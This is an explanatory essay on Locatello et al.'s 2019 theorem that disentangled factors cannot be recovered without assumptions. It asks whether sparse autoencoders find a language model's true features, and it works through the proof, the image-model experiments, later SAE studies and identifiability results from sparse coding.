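# Locatello et al.'s impossibility result on disentanglement and whether sparse autoencoders find true features

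## What the 2019 paper proved and what it measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for studying the inside of a neural network. A network such as a language model turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number in a list seldom has one clear meaning. An SAE splits each list into a few components from a large set, which it learns from the activations alone, without labels. Researchers then try to work out what each component stands for, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern. The question is whether the components are variables that the network itself represents, its *true features*, or only one workable way among many to divide up the same numbers.

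In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that no method can recover the independent factors that produced a dataset from the data alone, without assumptions about both the method and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 image models to test the methods then in use. Interpretability researchers now cite the theorem as a reason to doubt sparse autoencoders.

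### The terms

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x, with N entries, into a *sparse code* z, a list of K weights, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

x̂ = Dz + b

Here D is the *dictionary*, a matrix whose K columns, called *atoms*, are directions in activation space, and b is a constant offset. Training adjusts all the parts so that x̂ comes close to x while z stays sparse. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did this for a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. They kept z sparse by penalizing the size of the weights. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), the most popular method now is to keep the k largest weights and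 set the rest to zero.

K is usually much larger than N because of the *superposition* hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. If so, a dictionary with only as many atoms as dimensions would be too small to include them all. Bricken and colleagues asked whether networks are composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They did not commit to either view, but the recurrence of similar features in different models inclined them towards the first.

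The 2019 theorem concerns *disentangled representations*. Suppose that a few underlying factors, such as the colour, size and position of an object, determine each image in a collection. A representation of the images is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of its coordinates. Two sets of variables are *entangled* when changing one variable in the first set changes several in the second. Researchers have not agreed on a single formal definition of disentanglement, but most of them share this idea, and the theorem applies to it.

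A model is *identifiable* if the observed data admit only one solution, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) illustrate this with a coin in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. If the model's only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses will determine it. But suppose a computer produces each toss by drawing a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio of μ to σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same probability as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, so no number of tosses can distinguish them.

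*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability for learned representations. *Statistical identifiability* is agreement between independent training runs on the same data. *Structural identifiability* is agreement between what a model learns and an unobserved ground truth. Disentanglement is the case of structural identifiability in which the ground truth consists of independent factors. A method could have statistical identifiability without structural identifiability if every run learned the same wrong representation.

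An *inductive bias* is an assumption built into a method that makes it prefer some solutions to others that fit the data equally well. A preference for sparse codes is one example.

### The theorem

Papers on disentanglement use z for the hidden factors, while papers on SAEs use it for the learned code. In Locatello et al.'s setting, z is a vector of factors drawn from some distribution, and an observation x, such as an image, is generated from z. The learner has only the observations.

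Theorem 1 runs as follows. Let z consist of d factors, with d greater than 1, and let its distribution have a density that factorises, so that p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … with one term for each factor. In other words, the factors are continuous and independent. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, each mapping the set of possible values of z onto itself, for which both of these hold:

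1. At almost every point u, the derivative ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ differs from zero for every i and every j. Each output of f depends on each input, so z and f(z) are completely entangled.
2. P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for all u. The scrambled factors f(z) have exactly the same distribution as the originals.

Suppose a method has found a representation r(x) that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. Let ẑ = f(z) for one of the functions f, and consider a second world in which ẑ are the real factors. There, the process that makes images starts from ẑ, undoes f to get z, and then continues as before. Since ẑ has the same distribution as z, the second world produces the same images with the same frequencies. But r(x) is entangled with ẑ, because each coordinate of r(x) depends on a single coordinate of z, and each coordinate of z depends on all the coordinates of ẑ.

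So no method can be right in both worlds, and the images don't show which world produced them. If the original factors are colour and size, the rival factors are two blends of colour and size, spread just as evenly over their ranges and just as independent of each other. A person would call colour and size the natural description, but nothing in the distribution of the images favours it.

The follow-up *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2020) points out that the impossibility result holds even with infinitely many observations, whereas simple supervised methods such as nearest-neighbour classification converge on the right answer with that much data.

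### The proof, with two factors worked out

The proof uses the symmetry of the Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. A cloud of points whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussians is round, so rotating it about its centre leaves its distribution unchanged. If the factors were Gaussian, any rotation that mixed all the coordinates would serve as f. The appendix to the 2019 paper extends this argument indirectly to every other factorised distribution.

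First, replace each factor by its percentile, the probability that the factor takes that value or a lower one. Call this map g. Whatever the factors looked like before, they are now independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Next, turn each percentile into the value that has that percentile on the standard bell curve. Call this map h. The factors are now independent standard Gaussians and form a round cloud. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix A, which is to say a rotation or reflection, chosen so that none of its entries is zero. The cloud keeps its distribution, but every coordinate is now a mixture of all the old ones. Then undo h and undo g, which restores the original distribution. Written out, the function is

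f(u) = g⁻¹( h⁻¹( A · h( g(u) ) ) )

The functions g and h and their inverses act on each coordinate separately, so only A mixes coordinates. By the chain rule, the derivative of output i with respect to input j is the entry of A in row i and column j, multiplied and divided by nonzero slopes. Since no entry of A is zero, none of these derivatives is zero.

Locatello and colleagues get infinitely many such functions from a family of reflections, A = I − 2vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and v is a unit vector whose first entry is √α and whose other entries are all equal. Each value of α between 0 and 0.5 gives a different matrix with no zero entries, and therefore a different f.

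An example with two factors shows this. Colour and size are each uniform between 0 and 1, and A is a rotation by 45 degrees. The factors are already percentiles, so g leaves them unchanged. If both are 0.5, converting to the bell curve gives the point (0, 0), which the rotation leaves in place, and converting back gives (0.5, 0.5).

If colour alone moves from 0.5 to 0.84, the point becomes (0.99, 0), because the 84th percentile of the bell curve is about 0.99. Rotating the point by 45 degrees gives (0.70, 0.70), since each coordinate is 0.99 times 0.707. The value 0.70 is at about the 76th percentile, so changing colour alone moves *both* new coordinates from 0.5 to about 0.76. Changing size alone by the same amount moves them to about 0.24 and 0.76, so size also affects both.

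Converting the coordinates to a bell curve before rotating them, and converting them back afterward, keeps the points evenly spread over the unit square. A plot of the new coordinates would therefore look like a plot of the old ones. Rotating the square directly would push its corners outside the original square, and the change would be visible in the data.

### Precedents and stated limits

Locatello et al. call their impossibility result "perhaps unsurprising" for readers who know the literature on causality or on independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent signals from mixtures of them. Two results from that literature put theirs in context.

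The encouraging result concerns linear mixing, in which each observation is a weighted sum of the hidden signals. Comon's *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994) describes the search for a linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. If the hidden signals are independent and not Gaussian, this recovers them up to order and scale. Loosely, this works because a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian combinations are the original signals. The method can't recover Gaussian signals, because every rotation of them looks the same.

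The discouraging result comes from *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999), which showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. A review by Hyvärinen and colleagues traces the idea to a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952. The construction keeps the first of two observed variables and replaces the second with its percentile among all cases that share the same value of the first. This percentile is independent of the first variable, whatever the data. Because one can transform the data in any way beforehand, almost any function of the data can pass for an independent component. The review describes the 1999 result as a slight generalisation of Darmois's construction and the 2019 theorem as "a slight variation".

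Locatello and colleagues adapted earlier work to construct an explicit rival set of factors that is entangled with the true set in every coordinate, which is what the disentanglement literature meant by failure. The construction also works for distributions such as the uniform, which lack the symmetry that makes the Gaussian case obvious.

Linear ICA also shows how an assumption can distinguish the real factors from their rivals. In the example with colour and size, f is nonlinear. If we knew that the images were linear mixtures of the real factors, we could rule out the rival factors, because they require a nonlinear mixing function. Defenders of SAEs reply that the linear decoder and sparse codes may supply the missing assumption.

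Locatello and colleagues state two limits on their result. First, the theorem covers only factorised distributions, in which the factors are independent. They expected a similar result to hold for dependent factors but did not prove it. Second, the theorem concerns *arbitrary* generative models. It shows that no method can succeed on every source of data, but not how likely a particular method is to fail on a particular source. Real data may have structure that a well-chosen bias can exploit, so the task may still be possible in practice.

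The theorem requires both a bias in the method and an assumption about the data. The bias narrows the many solutions down to a few, and the assumption is needed to make those few the right ones. With only the bias, a method might return the same wrong factors on every run, in which case it would have statistical identifiability but not structural identifiability.

### The experiment

The theorem left open whether the methods then in use had suitable biases, and most of the paper tests whether they did. It covers six methods, all versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE compresses each image into a few numbers with random noise added, then rebuilds the image from them. Its training includes a penalty when the numbers stray from a chosen distribution. β-VAE raises the weight of that penalty. AnnealedVAE starts with a tight limit on how much information the numbers can carry and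 relaxes it during training. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE directly penalise statistical dependence among the numbers, while the two forms of DIP-VAE push them towards zero correlation.

Locatello and colleagues trained each of six methods at six penalty strengths, on seven data sets, with 50 random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights. This produced 12,600 models, all with the same convolutional architecture and ten latent dimensions. The images were small and mostly synthetic. They showed simple shapes, cars, toys and coloured objects, and three of the data sets were variants that added random colours, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream* to the shapes. Because the true factors were known, they could score every model on six measures of disentanglement. One measure holds a single factor fixed over a batch of images and tests whether a classifier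 can identify that factor from the representation.

The penalties worked as designed, in that samples from the trained encoders had largely uncorrelated coordinates. In practice, however, people use the encoder's average output, without the noise, as the representation, and its correlations often grew as the penalty got stronger. The theorem suggests a deeper reason not to expect much from such penalties. The scrambled factors f(z) are exactly as independent as the true ones, so rewarding independence cannot by itself favour the true ones.

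The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, on average over data sets and measures. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. A run with a lucky seed and a poor setting could often score higher than an unlucky run with a good setting.

These averages combine very different results across data sets and measures. On SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, the method alone explained between 58% and 71% of the variance, depending on the measure. On Cars3D, it explained 1% for one measure and 37% for another. Without SmallNORB and the *Scream* variant, the average share for the method falls from 37% to 26%. So "the seed matters more than the method" is a sound summary of the whole study, but it doesn't reliably predict the result for a single data set. Variation between seeds also doesn't prove that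 the problem described by the theorem caused it, because the variation could come either from runs that settle on different but equally good solutions or from runs that trained badly.

Variation between runs would be only a nuisance if one could pick out the good runs. Locatello et al. tried to do so without labels and failed. They compared the disentanglement scores with quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the training objective, and found no clear pattern. They also tried choosing the method's settings on one data set, where labels exist, and using them on another, although even with good settings one can't tell which seeds will produce good runs. Settings chosen this way did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed. This fell to 59.3% with a new data set and to 54.9%, little better than chance, with a new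 data set and a new measure.

This is probably the paper's most damaging finding for anyone who hopes to use such methods on data with unknown factors. One of the 50 runs may well have produced a disentangled model, but finding it requires the true factors, and anyone who has those has less need for an unsupervised method.

The last experiment tested a common argument for disentanglement, that a disentangled representation should let a later classifier learn from fewer examples. Locatello et al. trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation, then divided their accuracy after 100 examples by their accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores were not reliably associated with a higher ratio. They were associated with higher accuracy on some data sets, but this may only mean that the scores partly reflect how much information a representation holds. Locatello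 et al. urged caution about the null result, because few of their models were well disentangled and they had not tested other possible benefits, such as interpretability.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the paper, added an eighth data set, with images of a robot arm, and increased the number of models to more than 14,000. The main conclusions did not change. The study still covers only one kind of architecture, on images with a handful of independent factors. Those factors take discrete values, whereas the theorem assumes continuous ones, so the experiment is not strictly an instance of the theorem. None of the models resembled an SAE, which has thousands of atoms and codes that are mostly zeros.

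Much of the field then turned to weak supervision. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), for instance, Locatello and other coauthors trained models on pairs of images that share some factors, without needing to know which. Others kept to unlabelled data but stated their assumptions openly. In 2026, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues assumed that the process generating the data roughly preserves distances, and found that an ordinary autoencoder followed by linear ICA could compete with specialised disentanglement models.

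## The argument from the theorem to doubts about sparse autoencoders

No single paper sets out every step from the 2019 theorem to doubts about SAEs, but at full strength the argument runs like this:

1. An SAE trains without labels. Its training rewards a close reconstruction of the activations and a sparse code, and nothing else.
2. Many different dictionaries can do well on both counts for the same activations.
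3. A good score therefore can't show that the atoms of one dictionary are the network's true features.
4. Interpretable atoms don't settle the matter, because the atoms of a rival dictionary may look interpretable too.
5. So anyone who claims to have found true features needs a further assumption about the network, and a reason to believe it.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate these steps with an example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each as its own direction, and the activation for a blue square is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions. A dictionary with six atoms, one for each colour and shape, reconstructs every activation exactly, using two atoms each time. A dictionary with nine atoms, one for each combination, is just as exact and uses only one atom each time. Both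 sets of atoms make sense to a person, but the sparser dictionary does not show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

A penalty on the total size of the weights, known as an L1 penalty, is also lower for the second dictionary. If the six directions are at right angles and every atom has length 1, the first dictionary needs two weights of 1, for a total of 2, while the second needs a single weight of √2, about 1.41. The forum post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* also raises the concern that the L1 penalty may lead an SAE to learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

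The 2019 theorem supports step 2 only by analogy. Its rival factors blend every factor with every other. Blending the entries of a sparse code in this way would leave hardly any zeros, so an SAE's sparsity requirement would rule out the result. The argument requires rivals that are themselves sparse and combine linearly, as in the example with colours and shapes, and the theorem doesn't provide them. How often such rivals arise in real networks is an empirical question.

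### Who makes the argument

The clearest recent statement of the argument is a position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that interpretability researchers claim more than their evidence supports. With SAEs, researchers claim that the atoms correspond to a unique set of concepts, but the evidence shows only that a sparse set of directions reconstructs the training activations well. Joshi and colleagues accept that the atoms may be interpretable, but argue that this does not imply they are unique or identifiable. They cite the 2019 theorem and Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 result in support.

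Joshi and colleagues also cite earlier work as evidence for step 4. Researchers often ask a language model to describe an atom, then score the description by how well it predicts when the atom is active. In the earlier work, these scores were high even on random structure.

Experiments on the network can rule out some rivals, but only those whose differences the experiments test. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the available text, no method can separate them. Their conclusion is milder than "SAEs don't find true features". They examine the conditions under which the structure a method recovers is causally meaningful, and suggest that researchers ask what a representation lets them do rather than whether it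 matches the true variables.

Other recent papers rely less on the theorem. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) notes that two models can fit the data equally well with no guarantee that either has recovered the process behind it, citing the 2019 experiments, and relates its own method to SAEs. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) cite the theorem as background on causal representation learning, the study of how to recover causal variables from raw data. They later call a canonical dictionary impossible, but because of the strong overlap they observe between SAE atoms, not because of the theorem. Nelson and colleagues, including Locatello, liken the disagreement between SAE training runs to the earlier problem with disentanglement.

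Another complaint predates these papers and concerns scholarship, so it doesn't depend on the theorem. Some AI safety researchers hold that work on superposition largely repeats work on entanglement, a term used in deep learning since at least 2012, and that the newer vocabulary has isolated two groups of researchers from each other and wasted effort. Others reply that groups commonly study the same problem under different names, and that this is often harmless because each may bring its own angle. In their view, anyone alleging duplication should identify an older paper that made the same points with similar experiments.

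### A test on formal languages

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to extend the 2019 study to SAEs. Like the image experiments, it uses data whose underlying variables are known, and it offers no new theorem.

The data came from three artificial languages with explicit grammars. Dyck-2 consists of correctly matched brackets of two types. Expr consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, so a reader must keep count of how many expressions are still to come. "English" is a small fragment of English with ten words for each part of speech. Menon and colleagues trained a small two-block transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on each language until more than 99% of its output was valid. They then trained SAEs on the output of each transformer's first block,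 with one to eight times as many atoms as that output has dimensions.

Many of the SAEs found recognisable atoms. In Expr, one atom's activity had a correlation of 0.97 with whether exactly one more expression was needed. In English, the correlation was 0.985 for an adjective atom and 0.999 for an adverb atom.

The results depended heavily on how the SAEs were trained. To test reconstruction, Menon and colleagues replaced the network's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and counted how often the output was still valid. The table gives the percentages for SAEs that keep only the k largest weights, averaged over dictionary sizes and values of k.

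| How the SAE rescales its data | Dyck-2 | Expr | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 49.27 | 99.88 | 92.46 |
| Inputs and atoms rescaled, with a learned offset | 3.48 | 69.14 | 50.12 |
| Inputs rescaled | 50.02 | 99.76 | 80.79 |
| Inputs and reconstructions rescaled | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

SAEs trained with an L1 penalty did much worse, with a best average of 33% and most close to zero. Menon and colleagues compare this sensitivity to what Locatello and colleagues found with images. The comparison is looser than it looks, because the theorem is about solutions that fit the data equally well, whereas an SAE that reduces valid output to zero has failed to fit. The table shows that small choices matter a great deal in practice, which is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that there are many equally good solutions.

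The causal test bears more directly on true features. If the network uses the variable that an atom tracks, changing the atom should change what the network does. Menon and colleagues fixed the counting atom in Expr at its largest observed size, at zero, and at the negative of the largest size, then let the network finish four incomplete sequences. The sequences needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the network supplied exactly those numbers at every setting. Fixing the adjective atom at a range of values had essentially no effect on the mix of words or on the grammar. So an atom can follow a concept almost perfectly while the network seems not to use that concept. The network may still use the variable, however, with other atoms carrying the same information and making up for the change.

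Results from larger networks are less bleak. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied atoms tied to a single word, in SAEs that other groups had trained on six language models. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, deleting such atoms significantly lowered the network's score for the word. But the size of the effect depended on which family of SAEs they used. With the LlamaScope family, the word returned to within twice its former rank 96% to 98% of the time. Cho and colleagues cite the 2019 paper only in passing, for the point that what an SAE recovers depends on its design and on the measures used. Their own result illustrates this, since the causal role of even the simplest atoms differed across families.

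The remedy that Menon and colleagues propose comes from the weakly supervised work on images, with neighbouring words in place of paired pictures. For each token, a word or symbol in the sequence, they find the token in the same sequence with the most similar sparse code. They blend the two codes, run the rest of the network on the blend, and penalise the SAE if the output differs from the same blend of the two original outputs. In symbols, if g stands for everything from the SAE's decoder to the network's output, training pushes

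g(λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂) towards λg(z₁) + (1 − λ)g(z₂)

for random values of λ between 0 and 1. With this extra term, the adjective atom did what one would expect of it: turning it up made nouns, the only words that can follow an adjective in this grammar, more likely. Pushing it far enough to shift the mix of words noticeably also ruined the grammar.

Menon and colleagues point out that the new term has its own bias. The formula pushes g to behave like a linear function, so it favours variables whose effect on the output is roughly linear. The SAEs found atoms for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, whose possible successors are the same wherever they occur. They missed nouns, pronouns and conjunctions, whose successors depend on the rest of the sentence, and found nothing useful in the bracket and arithmetic languages. This illustrates the 2019 lesson, because the added assumption made variables recoverable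 only if they satisfied it.

### A method with a stated guarantee

If some assumption is unavoidable, researchers can at least choose it openly and prove what follows from it. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues do this in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*. They cite the theorem to support the claim that unsupervised learning has infinitely many correct solutions, and they treat the sparsity of SAEs as one of several inductive biases that might narrow these down.

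Their running example is a language model that reads a short biography and predicts whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It tends to predict yes for lawyers and doctors and no for painters and teachers. For accountants and lecturers, its prediction depends on whether the person is a man or a woman. Two concepts, occupation and gender, explain the resulting four classes of behaviour. The aim is to find both concepts in the model's activations without specifying them in advance.

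The key assumption is that, for each concept, there is a pair of behaviour classes where changing that concept alone moves the model from one class to the other, and changing any other single concept does not. For accountants, gender is such a concept. Goyal and colleagues also make the more technical assumption that the concepts affect the (log) probabilities of the classes linearly. They prove that, under both assumptions, their training objective recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

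The method doesn't need labels for the concepts, but it does need the behaviour class of each input. The proof relies heavily on this information, which an SAE never gets. Goyal and colleagues concede that it is hard to check whether the key assumption holds for a real model.

Goyal and colleagues compared the method with 64 ready-made SAEs for the model Llama-3.1-8B, using real biographies and simulated behaviour. Their main score, disentanglement, is 1 if each learned coordinate captures at most one concept. The new method scored 0.86, while the best SAE scored 0.68 with all its atoms included. When they used the true concepts to pick the most predictive atom for each concept, the best SAE score rose to 0.76.

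That is a real gap, but the comparison favoured the new method. The experimenters had designed the simulated behaviour to satisfy the method's assumptions, and they acknowledge that the comparison is limited because the SAEs were not trained on the behaviour at all. They also suspect that SAE atoms are finer-grained than the concepts in the test. An SAE with separate atoms for doctors and lawyers would score lower for lacking one for "high-income occupation", a category the experimenters drew up from labour statistics, even if its atoms matched what the network represents.

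### Different seeds, different sizes

Two papers from 2025 did more than any theorem to make these doubts urgent, and neither cites Locatello et al.'s theorem. One reports a finding about SAEs that differ only in their random seed, and the other reports a finding about SAEs of different sizes.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 atoms, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the seed differed. Since atoms have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs them off so as to make the average similarity as high as possible. They did this twice, once for the directions that the encoder reads and once for those that the decoder writes, and counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner both times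 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 a right angle.)

By this standard the two SAEs shared 42% of their atoms. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 atoms, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of atoms still turned up in only one SAE.

Shared atoms had better descriptions on average, but the descriptions of many unshared atoms also scored well. One unshared atom was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, although the atom paired with it in the other SAE was almost unrelated. This is an example of step 4 of the argument in real data, since a person who looked at either SAE alone would find plenty of sensible atoms and no sign that the other run had found different ones.

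SAE runs could disagree even if every feature they found were true, because a network might have far more true features than an SAE has atoms, and each run could find a different selection. If this fully explained the disagreement, larger dictionaries should overlap more as they approached the full list, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. Longer training did increase the overlap, so part of the disagreement may come from runs that stopped too early, and large dictionaries may need more data.

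Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the training objective, which has many local optima where a run can get stuck. A better training procedure might fix this, but it could not fix the problem in the theorem. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than those that keep the k largest activations, and earlier studies of small L1 SAEs had reported more than 90% agreement. Yet L1 SAEs seldom produced interpretable atoms in Menon and colleagues' experiments on formal languages, so SAEs that agree more across runs may not be more interpretable.

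Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes to test whether they find *canonical* units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that don't divide further. They trained eight SAEs on the language model GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 atoms each, and tested completeness by moving atoms from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some atoms improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they carried information that it had missed. In the SAE with 1,536 atoms, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other atoms duplicated what the smaller SAE already had, and some of these resembled several of its atoms at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

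Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first to test whether those atoms divide further. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 atoms and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 originals. An atom for Albert Einstein split into pieces for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Given only the descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the correct original from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so a single atom in one SAE can correspond to a combination of atoms in another.

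The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original atoms, so the pieces it found don't fully make up "Einstein". Being able to split a direction also doesn't show which level the network works at. It may well use a direction for Einstein as a unit in some computations and the broader directions in others. Leask and colleagues don't claim to know whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task.

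## The reply that sparsity and linearity supply the missing assumptions

The 2019 theorem rules out recovery without assumptions, but an SAE assumes a linear decoder and sparse codes. Defenders of SAEs correctly argue that these assumptions together exclude the particular rival solutions in the theorem. However, an SAE usually has more atoms than the activations have dimensions, which creates a difficulty that the 2019 setting did not have.

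### What the two assumptions exclude

Suppose a network's activations are x = Dz, and someone proposes that the true factors are f(z), the scrambled factors from the proof of Theorem 1. A decoder that starts from f(z) must undo f and then apply D. Unless all the factors are Gaussian, f is nonlinear, so no linear decoder can do this. If they are all Gaussian, f is a rotation, and a linear decoder can undo it by rotating the atoms to match.

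Linearity alone still allows many solutions, because a decoder can cancel a rotation of any codes, Gaussian or not, by rotating its atoms to match. Sparsity distinguishes these rotations from one another. For example, if two atoms are at right angles and an input has the code (3, 0), rotating the code by 45 degrees gives (2.12, 2.12), and rotating the atoms to match leaves the activation unchanged. The code still has length 3, but it now has two active entries instead of one, and its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, has risen from 3 to 4.24. By contrast, rotating a Gaussian cloud changes neither the average L1 norm nor the number of zeros.

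The example works because only one entry is active. The same rotation turns (3, 3) into (0, 4.24), which is sparser. If active entries always equal 3, the original atoms have the lower average L1 norm only when both are active in fewer than about 41% of the inputs where at least one is active. This is why the L1 penalty gave the wrong answer for the coloured shapes, where a colour and a shape always occur together.

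Sparse codes also fall outside the theorem as Locatello and colleagues stated it. The theorem assumes that the factors have a probability density, which gives every individual value a probability of zero. An entry in a sparse code is exactly zero for most inputs, so it has no density. The codes still aren't recoverable from sparsity alone. If two entries are independent, the construction from the proof can mix their values on inputs where both are active and leave the codes for all other inputs unchanged. The new codes have the same distribution as the old ones and just as many zeros. Only the linear decoder excludes them, so the reply needs both assumptions at once.

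### More atoms than dimensions

When a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, one activation can have several codes, even if the dictionary is known. Consider three atoms in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 1) is twice the first atom plus the second, so its code can be (2, 1, 0). It is also the first atom plus 1.41 times the third, so its code can also be (1, 0, 1.41). Both codes are exact and use two atoms. Nelson and colleagues prove that dictionaries that allow several codes exist for nearly any number of atoms and dimensions, and note that this is well known in sparse coding, the older field that studies such decompositions.

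That field also has a condition that prevents the problem, and *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) summarises it for SAEs. The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2k, no two different codes with at most k active entries give the same activation. The difference between two such codes has at most 2k active entries, so if they gave the same activation, at most 2k atoms would combine to zero, which the spark rules out. The three atoms in the plane have a spark of 3, so codes with one active entry are unique and codes with two are not.

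An SAE has to learn its dictionary as well as its codes, which is harder. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved that the same spark condition is still enough with suitable data. Suppose that K atoms with a spark above 2k generated the data, that each data point is an exact weighted sum of at most k of them, and that the data include enough varied examples of every possible set of k atoms. Then any dictionary of K atoms that reproduces all the data with at most k atoms per point is the original dictionary, and its codes are the original codes, up to order and scale.

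The proof is simplest for k = 1, where every data point lies on the line spanned by one atom. A rival dictionary that also uses one atom per point must have an atom on each of these lines, so its atoms have the same directions. For k = 2, the points that use a given pair of atoms lie in a plane. With enough such points, at least two independent ones must also share a pair of atoms in the rival dictionary, so the rival pair spans the same plane. The plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 in the line of atom 1. Intersections like this recover the atoms one by one.

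This theorem doesn't apply to Leask and colleagues' coloured shapes, for two reasons. It assumes that every pair of atoms occurs in the data, but of the 15 pairs that six atoms can form, only the nine that combine a colour with a shape occur. It also compares only dictionaries of the same size, and the rival dictionary has nine atoms rather than six. An SAE's designer chooses its dictionary's size without knowing how many features the network has.

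The amount of data is another obstacle. With randomly drawn codes, Hillar and Sommer ask for k + 1 examples of every set of k atoms, which comes to 45 examples for pairs from six atoms. For 32,768 atoms with 32 active at a time, the size of Paulo and Belrose's smaller dictionaries, it comes to more than 10¹¹⁰ examples, whereas Paulo and Belrose had 8 billion tokens. That many examples are sufficient rather than necessary, and computer experiments suggest that less data will do. However, the theorem assumes data without noise, and it doesn't show that any training procedure will find the solution.

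A dictionary whose atoms look meaningless may still be correct. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that compressed small patches of natural images to half their size with a random matrix and learned a dictionary from the compressed patches. The atoms looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the full patches recovered the striped patterns seen in a dictionary learned from uncompressed images.

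*Enforcing Orderedness* cites a 2025 proof that an SAE that keeps only the k largest weights has unique features if its codes are exactly sparse and its reconstruction error is zero. Trained SAEs always leave some error, so a uniqueness guarantee for them needs a condition that tolerates it. One such condition is the *restricted isometry property*, which requires Dz to be about as long as z for every sparse code z, where D is the dictionary. This holds when the atoms in any small set are nearly at right angles to one another. Two clearly different codes then give clearly different activations, and a small error can't turn one code's activation into the other's.

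The code (1, −1) has length 1.41, and it gives an activation of the same length when the two atoms are at right angles. For "blue" and "blue square", which are 45 degrees apart, the activation has length 0.77. Swapping one atom for the other therefore changes the activation by only about half as much as it would at right angles, so the two could be easier to confuse when the reconstruction is noisy.

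A dictionary of random directions very probably satisfies the condition if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times k·log(K/k). With k = 32 active atoms out of K = 32,768, k·log(K/k) is about 222. The activations of Pythia 160M have 768 dimensions, which may be enough, depending on the constant. But learned atoms are not random directions, and Miller and colleagues found strong overlap among them.

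### What the network's own training contributes

An SAE trains without labels, but the network it analyses was trained with them. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that this training has already solved the hardest part of the problem. They suppose that hidden variables, such as the presence of an elephant, produce each image through a nonlinear process, and that the network turns the image into activations through another. By an existing theorem about classifiers, the two processes combine into a linear one if the network reaches the lowest possible classification loss and the data form clusters of a certain kind. The activations are then a linear mixture of the hidden variables, and sparse coding can recover the variables from it.

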